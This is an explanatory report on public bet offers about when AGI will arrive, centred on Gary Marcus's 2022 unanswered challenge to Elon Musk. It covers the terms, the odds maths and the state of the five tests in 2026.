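# Declined and unanswered bet offers in public arguments over AGI dates

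## What a bet challenge is and when it counts as declined

In April 2024 Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, guessed that AI smarter than any one human would probably exist around the end of 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about neural networks, offered to bet him $1 million that it would not. Days later, Marcus wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he had not heard from Musk.

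In this report, an offer is a public proposal to bet, and it becomes a bet only when somebody accepts it. A bet challenge is an offer addressed to a named person or to everybody who holds some stated view. Since 2022, people who doubt that human-level AI is close have issued a series of these challenges, for sums between a few thousand dollars and ten million dollars. People who think it could come soon issue them too. *A bet for Samo Burja*, by someone who had left a machine learning job for AI safety research, responds to a podcast on which the analyst Samo Burja said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come in 20 to 50 years but not in the next five. It offers him $1,000 against $100 that AGI will come within five years.

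### AGI, and why someone has to write terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) defined it in nearly those words for Fortune readers in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur and academic, matched Marcus's stake that year. There is no agreed test for AGI. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus called the term "pretty vague" and defined it as a general and flexible intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability" comparable to or better than those of humans. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder whom Marcus credits with the term's current usage, said he was happy with that definition.

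Two people can both accept that sentence and still disagree about who has won. They may differ on whether the AI must match average humans or the best ones, whether it must do so at every mental task or only most of them, and how often it may fail before it stops counting as reliable. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* shows how far apart the answers were in 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected an uneven sort of AGI within a couple of years, able to do almost any intellectual task that a person does at a computer. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, thought AGI had already arrived, but he meant an AI agent that builds a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia. Marcus thought the industry had mistaken imitation for intelligence. If Huang and Marcus had bet on "AGI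 by 2026" two years earlier, with no other written terms, both could have claimed to have won without misstating a fact.

The word superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, has the same problem. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk announced on X that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. Musk had not said which model he meant or named a test, so the two of them had nothing to check.

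A bet on AGI therefore needs terms, which are written conditions that replace the word "AGI" and decide who wins. For his 2022 offer to Musk, Marcus wrote a list of tasks. The offer to Burja borrowed a question from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Others drop AGI altogether and offer bets on the economy. Freddie deBoer, an essayist who expects AI to change much less than its promoters claim, did this in February 2026. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he wrote that he wanted to "get a little juice" out of an argument he had tired of making. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The economists Arnold Kling and Tyler Cowen, the latter a co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution, have also commented on these arguments. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer's reason for choosing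 unemployment, wages and output: they are measurable, whereas "fuzzy terms like AGI" let people "move the goalposts endlessly".

Every such substitute can give a different result from the claim it stands for. Musk predicted on 31 August 2026 that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* noted that he had left out physical work. A bet on whether a robot can cook dinner would therefore not test his prediction. Economic measures can also mislead, since a pandemic can raise unemployment regardless of AI, and AI could reach human level years before employers reorganise around it. So a person may believe the claim and still sincerely object to the terms of the bet.

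### The parts of an offer

A complete offer has seven parts. An accepted bet shows them best, because both sides had to agree on each one. Marcus and Miles Brundage published a bet they had both accepted on 30 December 2024. Brundage is an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI that October and expects fast progress.

| Part | What it settles | What Marcus and Brundage agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The view under dispute | Brundage's stated confidence in rapid AI progress |
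| Terms | What has to happen for each side to win | AI can do at least 8 of 10 listed tasks, from following a film's plot to writing Pulitzer-calibre books |
| Deadline | The last day that counts | End of 2027 |
| Stakes | What each side risks | $20,000 from Brundage, $2,000 from Marcus |
| Odds | The ratio between the stakes | 10:1 |
| Judge | Who rules on the result | A panel acceptable to both men, with broad discretion |
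| Payee | Who gets the money | A charity of the winner's choice |

The terms in the second row took a good deal of drafting. A task counts as done if it is feasible at modest cost, even if no company has built the product. The two men suggest a limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task. Ten separate systems, one for each task, would not count. They left out anything that needs a robot, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They later softened the task on mathematical proofs after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it.

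Terms can also be short. The parties to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) agreed to their terms on X over two days in August 2026. The condition is that US real GDP per person must rise by at least 15% within a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it won't.

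Many challenges on social media state only a claim, a date and a sum of money, leaving the other terms to be settled later. If nobody answers, those terms are never settled, and an observer cannot know whether the two sides could have agreed on a judge. A single sum with no stated odds normally implies even odds, meaning both sides risk the same amount. The sum can grow quickly. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus told Musk that moments after Marcus posted his doubts, Damion Hankejh, an investor and the chief executive of ingk.com, had offered to raise the stake from $1 million to $10 million.

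### Ignored, refused, countered, lapsed

An offer can go unaccepted in four ways, and "declined" in everyday speech covers all of them.

A bet challenge is ignored when no reply comes. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote in September 2026 that he had twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and that Musk had responded neither time. He also reports that The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the 2024 offer and got no answer, which gives that case slightly more support than Marcus's word alone.

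A refusal is an explicit no, with or without a reason. Unlike silence, it at least shows that the person saw the offer.

An offer is countered when the reply proposes other terms. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, reports that deBoer proposed a three-year window and Alexander countered with ten years. This is deBoer's account at second hand, but if it is right, Alexander was willing to bet on some terms, and the disagreement had narrowed to how soon the effects would show.

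Finally, an offer lapses when its deadline passes with no bet made. Lapsing can follow any of the other three. Musk ignored the 2024 offer in the spring of that year, and it lapsed at the end of 2025. The 2022 offer concerns what AI can do in 2029, so as of late 2026 it counts as ignored, not lapsed. Musk could in principle still reply, since Marcus set no deadline for a response.

Reports that blur these outcomes misinform readers about what people did. TBPN Digest blurs them on a single page, reporting that deBoer "made a wager" with Alexander, that Alexander "balked and countered", and that the bet "remains unsettled". A reader who stops at the first phrase would wrongly think the two had agreed to a bet. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) appeared on 3 June, within days of the first offer, and its headline presented a short silence as a refusal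 motivated by fear. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence* accurately described the same situation under the heading "Waiting for Elon Musk to respond". Whether a longer silence would be evidence of Musk's sincerity or insincerity is a separate, harder question, and answering it requires first knowing which of the four outcomes occurred.

### What the odds demand

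Odds translate into a probability. Suppose a bettor risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, and believes that the chance of winning is *p*. With probability *p* the bettor gains *b*; with probability 1 − *p* the bettor loses *a*. The average result is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*

and this is above zero exactly when *p*(*a* + *b*) is greater than *a*, which is to say when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability: the sum risked divided by the sum of both stakes.

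At even odds *a* equals *b*, so the break-even probability is one half. A bettor should be more than 50% sure of winning, whatever the size of the stake. When Hankejh raised the stake from $1 million to $10 million, he increased the possible loss but not the confidence required.

Brundage's side of the bet with Marcus requires much more confidence. He risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to break even. Someone who thought AI had an 80% chance of passing the test would sound like a firm believer in most conversations, but should still decline these odds. They would win $2,000 four times in five and lose $20,000 the fifth time, for an average loss of $2,400.

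Marcus risks $2,000 to win $20,000, so he profits on average if AI has more than about a 9% chance of falling short. The two sides' break-even figures add up to 100%, so both can expect to profit only if the odds fall between their beliefs. Taking a bet therefore reveals only a limit on what a person believes. Marcus could expect to profit whether he put AI's chance of success at 1% or at 85%, which supports his and Brundage's warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

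In their bet, both men pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. The 91% figure gives the odds exactly but overstates how much Brundage personally stood to lose.

Long odds can make a bet attractive to people who expect to lose it. In the growth bet, MacAskill's side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of explosive growth is 20% (60,000 / 300,000). Someone on that side could put the chance at 30%, think they will probably lose, and still be right to bet.

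All of this counts only money. Tying up a stake for years has a cost, the loser may not pay (counterparty risk), and winnings may be worth more or less in a world that AI has transformed. Each of these changes the point at which a real person would accept the bet.

### "Probably", "my guess", "I'd be surprised"

Most of the claims that provoked these offers used words that correspond only loosely to probabilities. In 2022 Musk wrote of 2029, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." Some people are surprised by anything with less than a one in four chance, and others only by something with less than a one in twenty chance, so his sentence could mean a probability anywhere from 75% to 95%. Any probability in that range would justify an even-odds bet, but only the top of the range would justify a bet that requires 91% confidence. Wadhwa and Marcus paraphrased the remark as a claim that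 AGI "would most likely be here by 2029", which is looser still, since an event with a 55% chance can be the most likely outcome.

Musk's 2024 prediction was more hedged than the million-dollar bet offer makes it look. He said "my guess is", then "probably", then "around the end of next year". A guess at a date is often the middle of a range. If a forecaster thinks AI has about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of December 2025, an even-odds bet on that date is worth about nothing to him on average. The word "around" makes the bet worse, because he would lose it if AI arrived in February 2026, even though that would fit his prediction.

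Musk has used firmer language elsewhere, sometimes alongside softer language. PYMNTS's *Musk Predicts AI Will Lead to Abundance When AGI Arrives* quotes him saying on a podcast "I think we'll hit AGI next year in '26" and then that he was "confident" AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Futurism's *AGI in the Sky* reports a larger shift over about a month. Musk first said that Grok 5, a forthcoming xAI model, "has a chance" of reaching AGI, and the magazine asked whether he meant ten percent. He later said that it "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI".

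Marcus sees "absolute confidence" in this record, citing Musk's phrases "for sure", "I am extremely confident" and "it's looking quite likely". "For sure" expresses certainty but "quite likely" does not, so a challenger who wants to hold Musk to his words would have to offer different odds for each phrase. Someone who puts the probability at 70%, a fair reading of "quite likely", should accept an even-odds bet on suitable terms and turn down the odds that Brundage took.

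## The 2022 offer to Elon Musk on AGI by 2029

On 30 May 2022 Musk wrote in a post to Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that 2029 "feels like a pivotal year" and that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then. He also hoped there would be people on Mars by that date. The Next Web reproduced the full post with its date. In it, Musk did not define AGI or explain why he had chosen 2029.

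Marcus answered on Twitter with an offer to bet. On 31 May he repeated it in an open letter in his newsletter, adding a list of tests and a proposed stake of $100,000. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, had meanwhile suggested that the two men place the bet on longbets.org, a website for public long-term bets. Marcus wrote in the letter that he had heard nothing from Musk about either idea.

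### How $100,000 became $500,000

Wadhwa was the first to match the stake. In Dialogue Review's *My $100,000 bet for Elon Musk*, he recalls that his $100,000 took the offer to $200,000 and that "several more tech experts" then brought it to $500,000. A VentureBeat (2022) article that dates Musk's post to "yesterday" already gives the total as $500,000, so the offer may have grown fivefold on the day Marcus published the letter.

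Fortune published the joint commentary by Wadhwa and Marcus on Friday 3 June. By then Kevin Kelly, a writer who co-founded Long Bets, had offered to host the bet there, next to an earlier bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on a related question. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, had tweeted that the tests would mark real progress. The organisers of the World Summit AI conference had offered to stage a debate. Marcus told VentureBeat that he would welcome a debate "with or without cash on the line".

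It is unclear who pledged the other $300,000. Marcus called Wadhwa "first among several", Wadhwa and Marcus credited "other experts in the field", and VentureBeat mentioned "several others on Twitter". None of them named the other contributors. If each contributor matched Marcus's sum, there were three others, but nobody reported that number.

Nothing about the offer was binding. Marcus closed the letter by asking Musk to get in touch "so we can agree to the ground rules", so he regarded the rules as still open. No account from that summer mentions a deposit or a signed agreement, and Kelly's hosting was also only an offer. If Musk had accepted, he would have needed to find out whether he was making one bet against a pool or five separate bets, and who would pay him if some of the five people dropped out.

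The backers had not settled who would receive the money either. Kelly's site is for bets with "philanthropic money at stake", so the winnings from a bet there would have gone to charity. Wadhwa wrote in Dialogue Review as though the winner would keep the money, joking that Musk could put the "easy money" towards repairing a private jet that a Tesla had hit.

### What Marcus argued in the letter

Before getting to the terms, Marcus gave Musk four reasons to doubt 2029.

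Marcus began with Musk's record of predictions. In 2015 Musk had said that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and according to Marcus he had said much the same every year since. The Next Web traced the promise back to 2014. Fortune (2024) added that Musk had once planned for SpaceX to fly to Mars by 2024, a date that later slipped to 2029, and that Tesla's Cybertruck had come out more than two years late.

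This is a fair reason to discount Musk's dates, though it applies more directly to things his own companies ship than to AGI, which many other companies are trying to build. By April 2024 he had also moved his date for very capable AI earlier, while his dates for cars and rockets had moved later.

The second reason was what Marcus calls the long tail problem. AI systems of the time learned from large amounts of data, so they did well in common situations and badly in rare ones, for which there was little data. Early progress is therefore misleading, because a system can handle almost all common situations and still be far from safe. His example was a Tesla Model Y that had crashed into a $3 million jet in a mostly empty airport a few weeks earlier, after its owner "summoned" it to drive itself over. Few training examples would have covered that. Marcus said nobody had a robust solution for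 rare cases yet, though he did not claim the problem was unsolvable, and he guaranteed that Musk would not ship fully self-driving cars in 2022 or 2023.

Third, he argued that intelligence has many parts and that AI had mastered only a few. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, was good at recognising objects but much weaker at planning, reading and common sense. Marcus had been showing audiences the same chart of these gaps for about five years and had hardly needed to change it. He thought seven years might not be enough to invent the missing tools, make them work together and turn them into products. He added that a domestic robot would be even harder to build than a self-driving car, because every home is different while roads are built to roughly the same standards.

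His last reason was that nobody had a good method for building complex cognitive systems, so developers fixed one fault and caused another. Programmers can reason about what ordinary code is doing, but engineers working on a neural network mostly try something, retrain and test again. He pointed to the logbook that Facebook's researchers had published while training OPT, a large language model. It recorded "a whole lot of mess".

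The last three reasons all assume that deep learning would not get much further without new ideas. Someone who expected bigger networks and more data to produce better planning, better reading and fewer odd failures could reject all three. Many people who expected AGI soon did think something like this, so the letter would have been less persuasive to them than to readers who already doubted deep learning.

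Marcus's conclusions are also milder than his tone. He wrote that seven years "might well not be enough" and told VentureBeat that things "might change in fifty or even twenty years". He never gave a probability for AGI by 2029, and the offer did not require one. Dialogue Review describes it as even money, so anyone who put the chance of AI passing the tests below one half could have made it.

### The five tests

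Marcus adapted the tests from something he had just written with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, for a person working with Metaculus. He worded them as predictions of what AI will not be able to do in 2029, and ordered them from the easiest for most people to those that need an expert. To beat all five, AI would have to do the following:

1. Film: "watch a movie and tell you accurately what is going on", including who the characters are and what their conflicts and motivations are.
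2. Novel: "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations". Marcus says the key is to go beyond the literal text.
3. Kitchen: "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen". This extends a test from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who asked whether a machine could come to your house and make a cup of coffee.
4. Code: "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", starting from a description in ordinary language or from conversation with a user who is not an expert. Gluing together code from existing libraries does not count.
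5. Proofs: take "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" in ordinary language and convert them into a symbolic form that software can check.

Musk would win if AI beat at least three, and Marcus would win if it beat two or fewer. Marcus reasoned that one or two successes would not show that anybody had "nailed the general part" of artificial general intelligence. The AI did not have to come from Musk or Tesla, because Marcus wrote "you (or anyone else)".

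In June 2024, two years after the offer, Marcus added a clarification that one system must pass all three tests, since three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". The terms that The Next Web copied out on 3 June 2022 do not contain this condition. It fits the purpose of the bet, and a fair judge might have required a single system anyway, but it makes Musk's side harder to win. Marcus could add it on his own because nobody had accepted the offer, whereas changing an accepted bet would have required both parties to agree.

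### Where the wording leaves room for dispute

The best evidence of how the bet's terms would have worked comes from people who turned them into forecasting questions, because these must resolve to yes or no.

*In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, quotes Marcus's code test in full but doesn't use it. Its author calls "bug-free" "silly" and "untestable". Large programs nearly always contain undiscovered faults, so no judge could certify that 10,000 lines have none. The Manifold question instead asks whether the AI's code has no more bugs than a human's. The author also dropped Marcus's rule about libraries, not knowing what he meant by it. All modern programmers build on existing libraries, and the strictest reading of the rule would require the AI to write everything in assembly language, low-level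 code that few people still write by hand.

"Arbitrary" causes a similar problem. An arbitrary proof or kitchen can mean one picked at random, or it can mean every one. On the second reading, an AI would fail the proofs test if it failed on one badly written paper. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* sets a threshold by requiring the AI to be able to convert at least 75% of the proofs that mathematicians post to the main online archive of papers in 2029. Marcus gave no threshold for "arbitrary" or for "reliably", which appears in both the novel test and the code test. Without one, people could disagree about whether a system that correctly answers 95 of 100 questions about a novel is reliable enough to pass.

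The novel test also leaves open whether the novel must be new. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten (2022) that language models could already answer questions about well-known books, and cited LaMDA, a Google chatbot, discussing *Les Misérables*. A model can do this by repeating what critics and students have written. Alexander supposed that Marcus meant a new novel that nobody had discussed. That is probably right, given the letter's line about going beyond the literal text, but Marcus did not specify this. If well-known books counted, AI could already have passed one of the tests in 2022. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that a small panel write the questions for the film and novel tests in advance and try them on people first to establish a human score. The commenter drafted sample questions on *Jaws*.

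The deadline is also ambiguous. Both Manifold authors noticed that "in 2029" could refer to the start or the end of the year, and both chose the end. Musk's "by then" is no clearer. If an AI first passed a third test in October 2029, Musk would win if the deadline was the end of the year but lose to Marcus if it was the start.

A judge would have had to settle all these questions, but Marcus did not name one. Both Manifold authors wrote that they would judge the question themselves, "not Gary Marcus", a sensible precaution in a market about his predictions. Musk would have wanted at least the same assurance. Marcus and Brundage later left the ruling in their bet to a panel.

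Marcus wrote the tests within a day or so, for a letter that asked its reader to help settle the rules. They are far more specific than Musk's post and were a good first draft, but they were not ready to decide a $500,000 bet. Their flaws don't mean that he wrote them in bad faith.

### The test that needs a robot

Only the kitchen test requires a body. An AI that understood recipes perfectly could still fail it because no robot hand could crack an egg, and the test would then have measured progress in robotics.

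Musk's side needed AI to pass three of the five tests, so if AI were certain to fail the kitchen test, it would have to pass three of the other four. If AI had a 70% chance of passing each test and the results were independent, the chance of at least three passes would be about 84% with all five tests in play. With a certain failure in the kitchen, it would fall to about 65%. These figures are only a rough guide, because better language models would help with several tests at once and the results would therefore not be independent. They suggest that the kitchen test lowered Musk's chances but did not decide the bet.

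Metaculus forecasters also considered the kitchen test much less likely to be passed than the others. Matthew Barnett had turned each test into a question on the site. In October 2024, *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* showed a 27% chance of success before 2030, and the same page showed 88% for the code test and 83% for the proofs test. By December, *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* showed 99% for the novel and film tests, and 96% for more than two of the five. If the novel and film tests are nearly certain to be passed, Musk's side needs only one of the remaining three and could win without the kitchen test. However, the combined question asks whether the achievements "come to pass", which separate systems might satisfy, while Marcus by then wanted one system to do them all.

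Musk also had little basis for objecting to the kitchen test, which involved a robot. In 2022 he was promising to show a working prototype of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, by September. Marcus told The Next Web that he did not expect truly general-purpose humanoid robots at scale "this decade". The two men disagreed about robots as well as AGI, so it was fair to include a robot test, though a forecaster with no views on robotics would have had a better case for leaving it out.

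### Could a sincere believer object?

Musk had not said what he meant by AGI, so the tests can be compared only with Marcus's own definition, which took human intelligence as the standard.

The tests vary in difficulty. Wadhwa wrote in Dialogue Review that most of its readers could manage at least three "without thinking too much", and they could, by following a film, discussing a novel and cooking dinner. An AI with the same mental abilities as one of those readers but no body would pass the film and novel tests and fail the kitchen test. To reach three, it would have to write 10,000 faultless lines of code or formalise research mathematics. Few people can formalise research mathematics, and no programmer reliably writes that much code without a fault. An AI could therefore match an ordinary educated adult in every mental respect and Musk would still lose the bet. VentureBeat defined AGI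 for its readers as the ability to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can, and the kitchen test is hard to justify under that definition.

The tests could also err in Musk's favour. Developers can train a system for reading, film and formal proofs, and it might learn all three and still be unable to hold down an office job for a month. Marcus required three passes to guard against this, and the single-system rule reduces the risk further, but neither rules it out.

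A person who expected AGI by 2029 could therefore object to the terms with a straight face. Whether the objections justify turning down the bet depends on how much they reduce the chance of winning. Let *q* be the chance of AGI by the deadline and *r* the chance that AGI, once built, would satisfy the judge. If AI never passes without being AGI, Musk's side wins with probability *qr*, and at even odds the bet pays on average when

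*qr* > 1/2.

If Musk's "surprised" meant a 75% chance of AGI by 2029 (*q*), he needs the chance that real AGI would pass the test (*r*) to be above about 67%. If it meant 95%, he needs *r* to be above only about 53%. Any chance of passing without AGI lowers both figures. So a believer should decline only if the drafting was bad enough to make real AGI fail about a third of the time or more. That is conceivable if "bug-free" is read literally and Marcus is the judge, but it seems unlikely with sensible readings and a neutral panel.

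Outsiders at the time thought the terms leaned Musk's way. In mid-June 2022 Alexander looked at the Metaculus forecasts for the five tests and concluded that they favoured Musk to win the bet, "except that he has yet to agree to it". He added that somebody else with a spare $500,000 could expect to profit by taking Musk's side. The forecasters were predicting how Metaculus would rule on its own questions, and Marcus might have judged the tests more strictly. Still, the forecasts make it difficult to argue that Marcus rigged the offer.

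Wadhwa and Marcus wrote in Fortune that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were "little more than off-the-cuff hunches". They left out the possibility that he believed it but disliked the terms, which Marcus's letter had allowed for by inviting him to negotiate. Someone who wanted to bet but disliked the terms would have replied with a different code test and a list of acceptable judges.

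### What Musk replied

Musk did not reply, as far as anyone reported. Marcus had heard nothing when he wrote the letter on 31 May, and told VentureBeat that he was not surprised. On 3 June he and Wadhwa wrote that there had "still been no word from Musk". On 7 June he added to the letter that a week had passed without an answer, despite extensive news coverage. A week later, Alexander called the bet "purely hypothetical" because Musk had not responded.

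Most of this account relies on the word of Marcus and Wadhwa, who had money and pride at stake. Their claim that Musk did not reply publicly is easy to believe, because the exchange took place on Twitter, where anyone could have seen an answer, and several journalists were waiting to write about one. There is only their word that he did not reply privately, though it would have been odd for them to hide an acceptance.

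It is less certain that Musk knew about the offer. The Next Web's writer thought it "virtually impossible" that he had not heard of it, and given the coverage he probably had. But that is a guess, because Musk receives an enormous number of posts every day and neither The Next Web nor VentureBeat reported asking him or his companies for comment.

Wadhwa wrote in Dialogue Review that Musk had "so far failed to accept our wager". This is accurate, but it would also be accurate if Musk had read the terms and said no. None of the accounts from 2022 quotes him turning the offer down, proposing other terms or mentioning it at all, so they show only that nobody found a reply.

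## Where the five tests of the 2022 offer stand in late 2026

The offer runs to 2029, so nobody has won or lost it yet. On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved in his ten-task bet with Brundage "still looks to be approximately zero". Four of the ten are revised versions of the film, novel, code and proofs tests he had set for Musk. If he is right about all four, the only test Musk's side could have passed is the kitchen test, which needs a robot.

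Researchers and companies published mixed results in 2026. AI has come closest to passing the two tests that need an expert, code and proofs, but it still does badly at following films, which almost anyone can do.

### Film

*Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a multiple-choice test about how the stories in well-known films work. Many of the models that handle images and text scored close to chance. Models that also used the soundtrack did better, but the best of them got 61.1% right, well below human performance. Lucky guesses count as correct on this test, whereas Marcus's test offers no options, so the AI has to explain what is going on in its own words.

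Part of the trouble seems to be that a model can give a plausible answer without following everything on the screen. *MultivationBench* (2026) tests whether models can track why characters act as they do in stories told through pictures and text. One score gives partial credit for naming some of the right motives, and the other requires exactly the right set. When several strong models got only the text, they kept much of their partial-credit score, but their exact score fell much more sharply. Most models also did worse once the stories passed a moderate length. A reader of Marcus's 2022 letter had suggested replacing all five of his tests with a similar one, in which an AI would read a few pages of a comic book and explain the plot, the characters' motives and the jokes.

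Low scores on film tests can also reflect a bad answer key. The questions in *LF-VideoQA* (2026) cover whole films and ask what the characters think, want and believe. Two people independently checked 150 of the questions, and both wanted to keep 83.3% of them. Both also judged 80.4% of the 494 factual claims behind the reference answers to be supported. So a model that disagrees with the key is sometimes right, and a judge in Marcus's bet would have needed a better key. The models that Bamman and colleagues tested still did poorly, though, since people did much better on the same questions.

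The case that AI will pass rests mainly on forecasts. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave the film test a 99% chance of success before 2030, but a best score of 61.1% in 2026 is a good reason to be less sure. The disputed word is "accurately". A lenient judge might pass an AI that gets the main plot right and misreads a few motives, but a judge who expects what an attentive viewer could say should fail today's models.

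How the AI takes in the film may also matter, because Marcus used the word "watch" in his test. *LF-VideoQA* includes comparisons in which models read a film as text instead. A model that did well from a screenplay would have shown that it understood the story, but it might not have met Marcus's condition.

### Novel

Forecasters were just as confident about novels. The Metaculus forecast of 99% came from 402 people, and Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* stood at 96% in April 2025. But a model may answer well about a famous book by repeating what people have written about it, as with LaMDA and *Les Misérables*.

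*SagaScale* (2026), a set of questions built from full-length novels, partly separates reading from remembering. The model must answer from the full text alone in one condition, and from what it already knows, without the text, in another. If it does equally well in both, its scores are no evidence of how well it reads.

Even a perfect score there would not show that a system had passed Marcus's test, however. An AI writes the questions and is instructed to make them objective and answerable from the book's text. Marcus said the key to his test was going beyond the literal text. The book may contain no sentence that settles whether a narrator is lying to herself, for example, and requiring objective answers tends to exclude such questions. The method also draws on Wikipedia articles about the novels, so other people have already summarised these books.

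Marcus and Brundage closed some of these gaps in their own bet. The AI has to read new mainstream novels without looking at reviews and draw the inferences "that would be clear to ordinary people". In the film task, it also can't make up events, which fits Marcus's complaint in September 2026 that machines still invent things.

The main question is therefore what "reliably" means. Inventing a scene after discussing a novel well for an hour is a worse mistake than forgetting a minor character's name, though each counts as one wrong answer. Of the five tests, this is probably the one a lenient judge would most quickly decide in favor of Musk's side. A strict judge would want a trial with unpublished novels, questions that people had answered first, and a count of invented scenes.

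### Kitchen

Home robots have improved faster than some roboticists expected. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were about 15 years away, published a set of challenges called the Humanoid Olympic Games. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reported that robots beat the set within months and had started folding laundry. One of the silver-medal challenges is to cook a sunny-side-up egg and put it on a plate.

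Frying an egg is still far from working as a cook by the standard in Barnett's forecasting question, which defines "competent" and "arbitrary" with numbers. The robot must work in at least three kitchens that it didn't see in training and prepare at least twenty dishes from an ordinary cookbook, each with three or more ingredients. It gets up to a week to learn where things are in a kitchen. It may take up to 130% of a professional's time and fail on at most 1% of dishes.

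The last condition is strict. A robot that failed 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of cooking 300 dishes in a row without a mistake (0.99 to the power 300), so it would take around 300 dishes without a mistake to be 95% confident that a robot meets the standard. A company could film one successful dinner long before it had that evidence. Many human cooks would also struggle to meet the standard, so a judge who used Marcus's looser wording might accept much less.

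Traders doubted that a robot would pass the kitchen test soon. A Manifold market that copies the result of Barnett's question put the chance of success before 2030 at 24% in September 2025, close to the 27% on Metaculus a year earlier. That price predates robots' quick success on Holson's challenges. By March 2026, traders on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave only a 32% chance that tall humanoid home robots would still be demonstrations in 2029, so they thought a wide release was more likely than not. However, buyers might want such a robot for laundry alone, even if it couldn't cook.

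The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a much bleaker view in Marcus's September 2026 article. He said that no humanoid robot in actual use was "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human", and that the rate of improvement was tiny. Brooks was talking about humanoids at work, whereas a robot cook could have wheels and work slowly during the test. Still, he and the forecasters are all pessimistic, and the kitchen remains the test that AI is least likely to pass.

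### Code

The change since 2022 is largest on the programming test. MirrorCode, a benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI, requires an AI to rebuild existing open-source programs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. It took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same job would take an engineer without AI help 2 to 17 weeks. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led the benchmark, solving 56% of the tasks, and one run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days without any human involvement.

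The models had probably seen the original programs in training, which could inflate these results. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that it can't fully explain the results. The models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they had apparently memorised.

According to Jarred Sumner's July 2026 account, AI ported Bun, his toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The port covered 535,496 lines, more than fifty times Marcus's threshold.

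Porting and rebuilding are easier than Marcus's test in one important way, because a working program already exists. The AI can check that program for thousands of small details about what the software should do, and can run the old and new versions side by side to find its mistakes. Marcus's test starts from a plain description or a conversation with someone who isn't an expert. If a shop owner asks for a booking system and forgets to mention refunds, the AI has no original program to show that something is missing, so it has to ask or guess what the owner would have wanted.

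Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes the same distinction in its title ("SWE" means software engineering). It describes AI completing jobs that would take people months or even years, if the results are easy to check. One example is a compiler for the C programming language that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. A compiler turns source code into a program a computer can run, and a new one can be tested on plenty of existing C code.

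Other results are much worse. *New benchmark out* (2026), a forum post about a benchmark called ProgramBench, reports that none of nine models fully solved any of its 200 tasks. In each task, the model got a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and had to rebuild the program. Opus 4.7 did best, but it passed at least 95% of the checks on only 3% of the tasks. The post is a second-hand summary, and some of the programs are very large, such as the database SQLite. But the same model solved more than half of MirrorCode, so quoting only one benchmark could make AI look either close to the goal or far from it.

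According to the post, the AI solutions that worked also tended to be shorter than the originals, with a median of 1,173 lines compared with 3,068. Marcus's test requires more than 10,000 lines, so an AI that did the same job in 4,000 would not have met the condition, however good the program was.

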